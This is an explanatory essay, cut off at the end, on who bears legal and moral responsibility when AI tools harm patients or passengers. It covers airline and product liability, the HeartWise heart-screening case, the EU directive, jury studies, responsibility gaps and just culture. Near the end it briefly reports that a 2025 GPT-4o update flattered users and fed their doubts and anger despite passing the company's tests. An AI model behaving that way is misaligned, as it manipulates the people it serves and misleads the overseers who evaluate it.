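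Passengers and their families rarely need to sue the pilot, because the airline is liable. On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline liable for death or bodily injury that an accident causes on board or during boarding and disembarking. The airline cannot avoid liability for the first 151,880 special drawing rights of proven loss (a little over $200,000; the unit is based on several currencies) by showing that it took care. It must also pay any proven loss above that amount unless it shows that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault.

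Suppose a passenger dies because a learned model gave the crew a false altitude, and the family proves a loss of $3 million. The family can collect the first $200,000 or so from the airline without showing why the model failed. The airline also owes the remaining $2.8 million unless it proves that it selected, maintained and used the system properly, in which case the family can sue the maker. An airline that has to pay can try to recover the money from the maker. A hospital patient injured by the same kind of error would have to prove negligence or a defect before receiving anything.

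Air traffic controllers in the United States are mostly federal employees, so victims sue the government. In December 2025, the government admitted that it shared liability for the January 2025 collision near Reagan National. However, federal law bars many claims over policy choices. If a bad forecast from the FAA's SMART tool contributed to a crash, the FAA might argue that its decision to adopt SMART was such a choice. That argument would be much harder to make about a controller's failure to keep two aircraft apart, so lawsuits would again focus on the actions of the person closest to the accident.

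### Why claims against software makers are harder

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. US courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked hip implant. A design defect affects every unit, and the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

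A maker can object that software is not a product. US law has traditionally limited products to physical goods, and many courts have treated software as a service or as information. Aviation charts were an early exception. After a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska in 1973, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that the pilots' approach chart was a defective product, even though the publisher had taken the procedure on it from the government. In 1991, the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court compared aviation charts to a compass and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

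Recent decisions have been more favourable to claimants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the design of a Character.AI chatbot her son used before his suicide. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, believes courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

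Even if software is a product, a single error does not prove a defect. Suppose a tool finds 90 of every 100 tumours, as its maker promised. Each of the ten patients whose tumours it missed would have to show that a better design would have found theirs. If a retrained version found five of those ten tumours but missed two that the old one caught, it would be more accurate overall, but only those five patients could cite it as the better design. Lawyers would need access to the model and an expert to run such tests, which few patients could afford without a large claim.

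The doctor's role further weakens the patient's claim against the maker. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device usually has to warn only the doctor, not the patient. A maker can also argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm, because the software only gave advice. But the experiments on automation bias found that doctors often follow wrong advice, so a maker can foresee that some of the software's errors will reach patients.

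FDA approval gives some makers another defence. In 2008, the Supreme Court decided that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a device that has passed premarket approval, the strictest review. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, including nearly all authorised AI devices, have much less protection, so patients can still sue over them. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether De Novo authorisation also blocks claims, according to Medical Economics.

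#### Contracts that move the cost to hospitals

A software contract can shift the cost of harm from the maker to the hospital in advance. Some contracts cap what the maker owes the hospital, and others require the hospital to indemnify the maker, or pay its damages and legal costs.

Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for a diagnostic tool, and the contract caps the maker's liability at one year's fees. A patient wins $4 million from the hospital, and the court attributes 70% of the fault to the tool. The hospital might recover $2.8 million from the maker if there were no cap, but under the contract it recovers $150,000 and bears the other $3.85 million.

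A patient harmed by an AI tool can still sue its maker, because the patient did not sign the contract between the maker and the hospital. But if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker, the hospital would end up paying for a successful claim. The maker would then have little financial reason to fix the tool, apart from protecting its reputation.

Some malpractice insurers have begun to limit coverage to uses of AI that the FDA has approved, according to Medical Economics. The Doctors Company had no such exclusion. A hospital that uses a general chatbot for diagnosis could therefore be indemnifying the chatbot's maker for a risk that the hospital's own insurer does not cover.

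### The Alabama heart-screening case

The Alabama Supreme Court dealt with several of these issues in May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (published on Justia). The case concerns Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of an inherited heart defect. The software involved used fixed rules rather than a learned model, but hospitals use many AI tools in the same way.

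In August 2015, Sampson went to a clinic that used a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". It labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements normal. HeartWise did not have a doctor review the report, and one of the clinic's owners, Dr Jeffrey Saylor, testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. A nurse practitioner told Sampson, in effect, that he was healthy. Seventeen days later, he collapsed and died of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

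His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. A lower court dismissed her claims without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld part of that decision and reversed the rest.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissed | She had not alleged or proved a fault in the work HeartWise was responsible for |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its advertising helped persuade Sampson to go |
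| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the lower court to dismiss this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissed | Sampson was already there when he saw its sign and brochures |

The developer, HeartWise, escaped liability only partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, the reason Bettelheim gives. The court accepted that a material mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient, and said the company would have been responsible for entering the data wrongly or using inaccurate rules. Alicia Sampson's complaint instead blamed HeartWise for failing to diagnose her husband, which was the clinic's job. Her lawyers later argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but this was not in the complaint and their experts did not support it. One expert, a cardiologist, said the programme suited people in their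 fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

Under the judgment, a patient's lawyers could therefore still argue that an AI model is inaccurate, but they would have to prove it. This would be harder than in Sampson's case, because an expert could compare HeartWise's rules with medical guidelines, but no one can compare a learned model's internal numbers with them. The lawyers would need tests showing that the model performs badly on patients like their client.

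The fraud claim may worry makers more. HeartWise's brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", while its lawyers described the programme as mere screening. An AI company could face the same contradiction in court if it advertises better diagnoses than doctors make but its contract says the product only assists doctors. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it caused the death.

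### What changes in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but excludes free open-source software supplied outside a business. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, though a substantial later change can bring them under the new one.

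A claimant does not have to show that the maker was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several changes make this easier to prove:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
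- A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker then has to rebut the presumption.

A maker remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety. It can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the maker's representative in the EU.

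Unless a country has opted out of this defence, the maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the best knowledge available, not what the company knew. Makers of learned models will probably rely on this defence when a model fails unexpectedly, but it should be weak where a test on a new hospital's patients would have exposed the problem.

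The directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue when someone's fault led to harm involving AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for using an AI tool carelessly therefore still depends on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

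### One missed tumour under both kinds of law

A man's chest scan shows a small lung tumour. An AI tool marks nothing on the scan, and a radiologist employed by the hospital reports it as normal. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds that the cancer has spread. The man dies, and his family considers whom to sue.

| Defendant | What the family must prove about the error | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
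| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have found the tumour | Malpractice insurer |
| Hospital | The radiologist was negligent, or the hospital chose or monitored the tool carelessly | Hospital or its insurer |
| Maker, in the United States | The software is a product with a defective design or an inadequate warning | Maker or its insurer, unless the hospital has indemnified it |
| Maker, in the EU under the new directive | The software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, with help from the presumptions | Maker or importer, or their insurers |

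The claim against the radiologist is usually the easiest to prove, because another radiologist can look at the scan and testify that the tumour was visible. In the EU, the family might also have a strong claim against the tool's maker if the tool missed tumours of that size more often than the maker had stated.

The family must also prove that the error caused the death, whichever of these defendants they sue. Suppose that, out of 100 such patients, 70 would survive with a prompt diagnosis and 20 with a late one. Of the 80 who die after a late diagnosis, 50 would otherwise have lived. That is 63%, so the delay more likely than not caused this man's death. If the numbers were 40 and 10, only 30 of the 90 deaths, or 33%, would be due to the delay, and the family would lose under the ordinary rule. Some US states compensate families for the lost chance of survival. There, the family might receive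 $600,000 if the total loss were $2 million and the chance of survival fell by 30 percentage points. The EU directive leaves this question largely to national law.

If the tool had marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed the mark, the maker would have a nearly complete defence, because its product worked. The family would have a stronger case against the radiologist and the hospital.

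If the tool had filed the report on its own, as Vara's software may now do for normal mammograms in Europe, there would be no radiologist to sue. The family would have to prove that the hospital was careless or that the software was defective. In the United States, patients could therefore lose their most practical legal claim as AI takes over more of the work. The new directive only partly solves this problem in the EU, because the maker can still argue that its tool was as accurate as anyone was entitled to expect.

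### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how ordinary people might decide such cases. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, with serious harm to the patient, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the comparison figures for the brain bleed.

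| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

A correct AI flag raised the share of participants who ruled against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, this gave the radiologist little protection unless participants saw the AI's error rate. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when AI had flagged the disease. Participants were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had dismissed a flag if they knew how often the AI's flags were wrong.

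Some of this extra blame is reasonable. A radiologist who has seen a flag knows more than one who has not, and should look again. How carefully they should look depends on how often the tool's flags are correct. A radiologist needs a very good reason to dismiss a flag if nine in ten are correct, but has to dismiss most flags if only one in 20 is. Jurors also see a biased sample of these decisions. If a radiologist overrules 100 flags and is right 97 times, only the other three cases could lead to a lawsuit.

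Error rates correct part of this bias, so hospitals should record them among their own patients. The rates can't show whether the radiologist looked carefully on the day, which the jury has to decide.

The participants read a short summary and answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The exact percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly. The difference between the groups is more informative, because lawyers settle claims based on what they think a jury would do.

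An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) had similar results. They asked about 2,000 Americans to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a drug dose. Participants considered doctors who rejected advice to give the standard treatment less reasonable than those who accepted it. When the AI advised an unusual treatment, participants did not see doctors who rejected the advice as more reasonable than those who accepted it. Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently blamed physicians more than they blamed AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

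#### Reading the scan twice

In a later study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the penalty. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI was again right and the radiologist wrong. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it. About 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault in the first version and 53% in the second, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

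The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first study, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty. The study did not cover cases that the AI also missed, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out. It also did not measure whether the extra reading helps patients. In other experiments, doctors who judged a case before seeing the AI's answer still abandoned some correct judgements after seeing it. A hospital could therefore pay for an extra reading that does more to persuade jurors than to reduce errors.

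Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If one flag in 20 is correct, a radiologist who is afraid to dismiss any will send 19 healthy people for further tests for each sick person. The legal risk would then effectively let an advisory system make the decision.

### Who can best prevent the harm

Many lawyers and economists think liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, an idea Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose one fault in an AI model causes $10 million of harm a year across 500 hospitals, or $20,000 at each. The maker could fix it for $1 million, while each hospital would have to spend $50,000 a year to catch the errors. If the hospitals are liable, none will spend $50,000 to save $20,000, and the fault will remain. If the maker is liable, it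 saves $9 million in the first year by fixing the fault.

The example assumes that every victim claims in full. If only 2% did, the maker would pay $200,000 a year in damages and might leave the fault unfixed for several years. Putting liability on the right party therefore improves incentives but can't replace checks by regulators.

Who can most easily prevent harm also depends on the error. The AI's maker can best correct a fault that appears everywhere. A hospital can best choose an alarm threshold for its own patients. For example, the second Epic Sepsis Model needed different settings at Michigan and Emory. A doctor can best notice when the AI's advice conflicts with what the patient has just said.

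#### The AMA's proposals

The AMA's October 2026 framework divides duties along similar lines. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when they don't control much of the tool's development and use. The framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

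This fits Calabresi's principle well, particularly on indemnities, which can free the maker from paying for faults that only the maker can fix. It is also much better than making the doctor solely liable. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360 that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards does that. Sole liability might make doctors more careful, but it gives the maker no reason to improve a model whose errors doctors can't see.

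In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular tool would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

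The insurance rule is sensible, because a patient gains nothing by winning a case against a start-up that has no money. It is also sensible to hold liable whoever requires doctors to use a tool, since doctors who can't refuse it can't avoid its risks. The shield for physicians is harder to justify. If it covered a doctor who approved an obviously wrong dose without reading it, it would protect the person best placed to prevent the harm and weaken the supervision that the AMA itself wants to keep.

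Much depends on what "as intended" means. Makers of advisory tools usually state that a doctor must review the output independently. A court could decide that a doctor who missed an error had not reviewed the output properly, and the doctor would then lose protection in the cases where doctors most want it. A narrower law could protect doctors from liability for errors they had no reasonable way to detect, such as a recommendation made without laboratory results that the software failed to load. Ordinary negligence law should already excuse most of these errors, though the jury experiments suggest why doctors don't want to rely on it.

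Surgeons seem less inclined to give up responsibility than their lobby. Medical Economics describes focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, most of whom accepted that final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI. Some wanted to share it if they had followed the system's instructions properly.

#### Hospitals and device makers

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because a hospital may not be able to find flaws in a model it can't inspect. This is right for faults that affect every site, since a vendor that collects reports from 500 hospitals could notice an error that each hospital sees once a year. But the vendor may not know that a hospital has replaced its scanner or started treating sicker patients, so hospitals that left all monitoring to vendors would miss the failures they are best able to prevent.

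AdvaMed, the trade association for US medical device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Matching the burden to the risk is reasonable, but the maker of a high-risk tool is often the only party that can compare its results across hospitals, and patients may need those results to prove a defect. Light monitoring of these tools would make errors harder to prevent and to prove in court.

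#### The standoff over AI agents

Liability is most disputed for AI agents. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. He said the healthcare provider is currently liable in most US states. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability, and he saw Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a sign that more companies might accept some of the risk.

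Control is a good guide to how a hospital and an AI developer should divide liability. A hospital decides which records an agent can open and whether it may send an order without approval, so the hospital should answer for giving it too much access. A developer that can change the model overnight should answer for the effects of those changes. If the agent misuses access that it needs for its job, and the hospital can't see why, the developer can usually do more to prevent a repeat. If the developer insists on controlling the agent but leaves the hospital with all the liability, the developer has less reason to prevent harm.

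## Whether safety depends on having a person to blame

A court can send a grossly careless doctor to prison, but it can't punish a model. Some people conclude that AI should not do safety-critical work, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

Accountability serves several purposes, and the objection does not distinguish between them. Charles Vincent and colleagues (1994) asked 227 patients and relatives why they were taking legal action over medical injuries. Many wanted money, but they also wanted to know what had happened, to hold staff accountable, and to protect other patients from the same error. The table lists five such purposes and what each party can contribute.

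| Purpose | Doctor | Pilot | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the error | Can give reasons, which may be wrong | Can give reasons, if alive, and recorders can test them | Can disclose designs, tests and complaints, but may resist | Leaves logs, but may invent its reasons |
| Compensate the victim | Usually through an insurer | Usually through the airline | Yes, if it has money or insurance | No, because it owns nothing |
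| Deter carelessness | Fears lawsuits and losing a licence | Fears the same, and would die in the crash | Fears losing money | Has no known fear of penalties |
| Correct the cause | Can learn, but mostly alone | Can retrain, and regulators can change procedures for all pilots | Can redesign or withdraw the product | Changes only when its maker changes it |
| Acknowledge the wrong | Can apologise sincerely | Can apologise sincerely, if alive | Its managers can apologise | Can produce an apology, with no evidence of remorse |

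A model can do little of this by itself, but the company that builds it and the hospital or airline that decides to use it can together serve all five purposes. The objection is therefore much stronger against a system whose maker is anonymous, bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts.

### How much safety comes from punishment

Punishment deters people best when they have time to weigh the risk. It may stop a surgeon from operating drunk, but a nurse who misreads a label has not decided to take a risk. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and found that most showed no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. The studies compared stronger and weaker legal pressure, so they can't show what would happen if doctors faced none.

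Managers usually have time to weigh the risk when they decide how long to test a model or what to do about complaints, so penalties are more likely to deter them from careless choices.

Acknowledgement matters to victims whether or not it prevents the next error. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting mistakes, apologising and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, but it suggests that many families do not need to see a doctor punished. A hospital could also admit mistakes made by an AI system it had chosen.

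### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Matthias (2004) gives a more precise version of the objection in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently foresee and control. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, its owner is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its owner nor its manufacturer could have predicted. Blaming either would be unfair, so no one is responsible for the harm.

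One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers bias it towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers. A healthy patient diagnosed with cancer still suffers, though the programmers did their best. An experienced pathologist could check each result and take responsibility for it, but the program is meant for places without one.

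The argument is weaker for a model that stays fixed during use, as most medical models do. Its maker can't foresee every error but can test the version used on patients and estimate how often it will fail. Matthias, however, told The Irish Times in 2023 that the gap still had no accepted solution and that newer AI had widened it.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong target. The commander sent it into battle but did not control its choice. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

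That conclusion does not easily apply to hospitals. Unlike enemy soldiers, patients can agree to a risk for their own benefit, and people already die of rare drug reactions that are nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. A medical AI system would come close to doing the same if its maker, the hospital and the doctor could each blame the others after every error.

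### Whether the gap exists

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the argument, a person is responsible for any harm that can be traced to them. If the harm can't be traced to anyone, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard adds that people already answer for things they can't fully predict, such as their dog biting someone.

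This is a good reply to someone who insists on blaming a person for every death. It is less helpful to a family that wants an explanation, since a doctor may be blameless and still unable to say why the software recommended the fatal drug.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this confusion by separating four problems:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame.
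- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own decisions to each other, such as a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap exists when a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor built the system.
- An active responsibility gap exists when designers or users don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

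Each of the four needs a different remedy. Insurance doesn't help a doctor explain a diagnosis, and a clearer explanation doesn't make a manager care about safety. All four can occur without a learned model. In the case of Joshua Sampson, who died, HeartWise's heart-screening software used fixed rules, yet the company and the clinic each expected the other to be responsible for the diagnosis.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend the culpability gap by comparing AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still dispute what it means for AI. Agreed standards for testing and monitoring would therefore close part of the gap, because a company that ignored them would clearly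 be at fault.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think the debate focuses too much on knowledge and control. People often don't know why they acted and make up reasons afterwards, but others still hold them responsible. They argue that the main thing AI lacks is vulnerability to the people it harms. A doctor has to face a harmed patient's family, while the engineers who chose a model's training data may never learn that the patient existed. Companies could reduce this distance by having the people who approve a model read accounts of the injuries it caused and meet some of the families.

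Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she decides, and may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare her that guilt. This is a humane argument for a narrow set of cases, but someone still has to write the rule for who gets the ventilator and defend it to the public.

### The moral crumple zone

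A person can also get too much of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the indicator they relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline put most of the blame on "human error". It later emerged that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Elish sees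 the same pattern in the reaction to Air France Flight 447.

The operators did make mistakes, and so did the safety driver in another of Elish's cases. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

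Blame can even lead to a killing. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after an air traffic controller, Peter Nielsen, told one of them to descend. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed Nielsen. Three months later, German investigators reported that Nielsen had been covering two workstations alone at night, while maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the collision warning system. A Swiss court later convicted four managers at his employer.

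These cases show the risk of putting a professional in charge mainly so that someone can answer for the outcome. Blame is fair only to the extent that the professional could have prevented the error.

### Legal personhood for AI

Giving AI systems legal personhood would let a victim sue the system itself. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that granting AI rights or personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). A company could say that the AI caused the harm and that its staff only built it.

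The best practical case for making AI systems legal persons is that companies already are, and nobody thinks this gives them feelings. If the law required an AI system to hold its own insurance, an injured patient would always have someone to sue, even when no human was at fault. Danaher cites the philosopher Christian List, who argues that some AI systems could bear responsibility in roughly the way organised groups do.

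There is also a moral case for blaming the AI system itself. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that a system's harmful behaviour can reflect what it values, and that the system can then deserve blame in an everyday sense. One can accept this without supporting punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further, arguing that guilt helps people correct their errors and that future robots could have a mechanism that does the same.

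Compulsory insurance for makers and hospitals would pay victims just as reliably, without creating a new legal person. Personhood could leave victims worse off, because a company could give its AI system a small fund and victims could claim nothing more once it ran out. The Pope's warning is therefore persuasive for present systems, though whether future ones will deserve personhood remains open.

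An experiment suggests that people are willing to blame an AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story with either a human or an AI pilot. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human, but their average rating for it was still above the middle of the scale. They held the commander more responsible when he had sent the AI. The total blame hardly changed, but some of it went to a machine that can't pay compensation, apologise or fear prison. People who read a short story about a war crime may judge differently from a patient's family, but a company trying to hide its own fault could exploit this tendency.

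### How aviation separates learning from blame

Although there are people to blame for aviation accidents, investigators try to learn from the accidents without blaming anyone. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, makes prevention the only objective of an investigation. Investigators work separately from courts and regulators' disciplinary staff. The countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part, with advisers from the manufacturer. Authorities should not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for uses other than the investigation unless the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

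Most warnings come from events that hurt nobody. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names from reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

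The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report certain events within 72 hours. It also defines just culture, under which employers and authorities should not punish front-line staff for actions that match their training and experience, but need not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. National criminal law still applies. France, for example, prosecuted Airbus and Air France over Flight 447 although its investigators had already published their findings.

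There is strong evidence that protection produces more reports. After Denmark protected air traffic controllers from punishment in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. It is harder to show that more reports prevent accidents. A US government and industry group that uses such data says its work helped cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft, training and warning systems also improved over that period, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from reporting. The clearest evidence comes from individual changes. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns of approaching terrain.

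The people around an AI system need just culture, even though the system itself has no career to protect. An engineer who notices that a model misreads certain scans may fear for her job, and a doctor may not want to admit that he approved a wrong dose without checking. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people who run a system acted in good faith on the information they had. Just culture could protect the engineer and the doctor who report honest mistakes while allowing authorities to punish a manager who hides test results.

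### What medicine fails to record

Hospitals have had incident reporting for decades, but it misses much of the harm. The US health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospital staff had reported about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. A 2025 review that also counted other ways of detecting harm found that hospitals still missed about half.

Fear of punishment is only one reason staff don't report errors, since they often don't recognise an event as reportable. But one case shows why the fear is reasonable. In 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode a safeguard on an automated drug cabinet, took out the wrong drug and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the error at once. In 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge gave her three years' probation. Supporters of just culture can disagree about whether she was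 grossly negligent, since she had missed several warnings, but other nurses learned that admitting an error might lead to prosecution.

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. This works fairly well for a pump that breaks, but a tumour that an AI device misses may not be discovered until much later, and the miss may not be recognised as a malfunction.

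Reporting on AI medical devices is poor. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices, and a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices. AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, but another 148 did not contain enough information to tell. The small number of reports doesn't show that AI devices are safe, because people may not have recognised the errors.

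England has tried to copy aviation more closely. Its Health Services Safety Investigations Body, independent since 2023, investigates without assigning blame and protects what witnesses tell it. In 2025, the government announced plans to move the body's work into the general care regulator.

### Correcting every copy at once

Supporters of AI point out that a company can correct a model everywhere at once, while each doctor has to learn separately. United's pilots learned from their airline's near miss, but TWA's pilots did not. A corrected model could reach 500 hospitals overnight, and every copy would keep the correction. This may be the best reason to think that safety could improve without anyone to punish.

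But someone has to notice the fault first. Suppose a model makes a particular dangerous error once in 5,000 cases, and each of the 500 hospitals uses it on 1,000 patients a year. There will be 100 errors a year, but a typical hospital will see one every five years. If staff report 14% of them, as in the 2012 review, and a third of the reports are too vague to use, the maker will get about nine usable reports a year. Those might reveal a pattern if they all go to one place, but no single hospital could find it.

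Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the most consequential failures are often plausible enough to pass as normal work. They also fear that as organisations come to depend on AI, they will lose the ability to notice errors.

The maker then has to find the cause, and outsiders may not be able to check its answer because the design is secret. Finally, the correction must not create another fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The results of the company's standard tests had looked good, although some testers had thought the model felt slightly wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The episode shows how quickly a company can both spread and reverse a mistake. Millions of users could see the flattery for themselves, but a small change in how a model reads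 kidney tests would be much harder to spot.

Correcting a model centrally is therefore an advantage only if hospitals send their reports to a shared system, outsiders can test the model, and the maker reruns old cases before each release. This does not yet happen reliably in medicine.

### What an investigator would need

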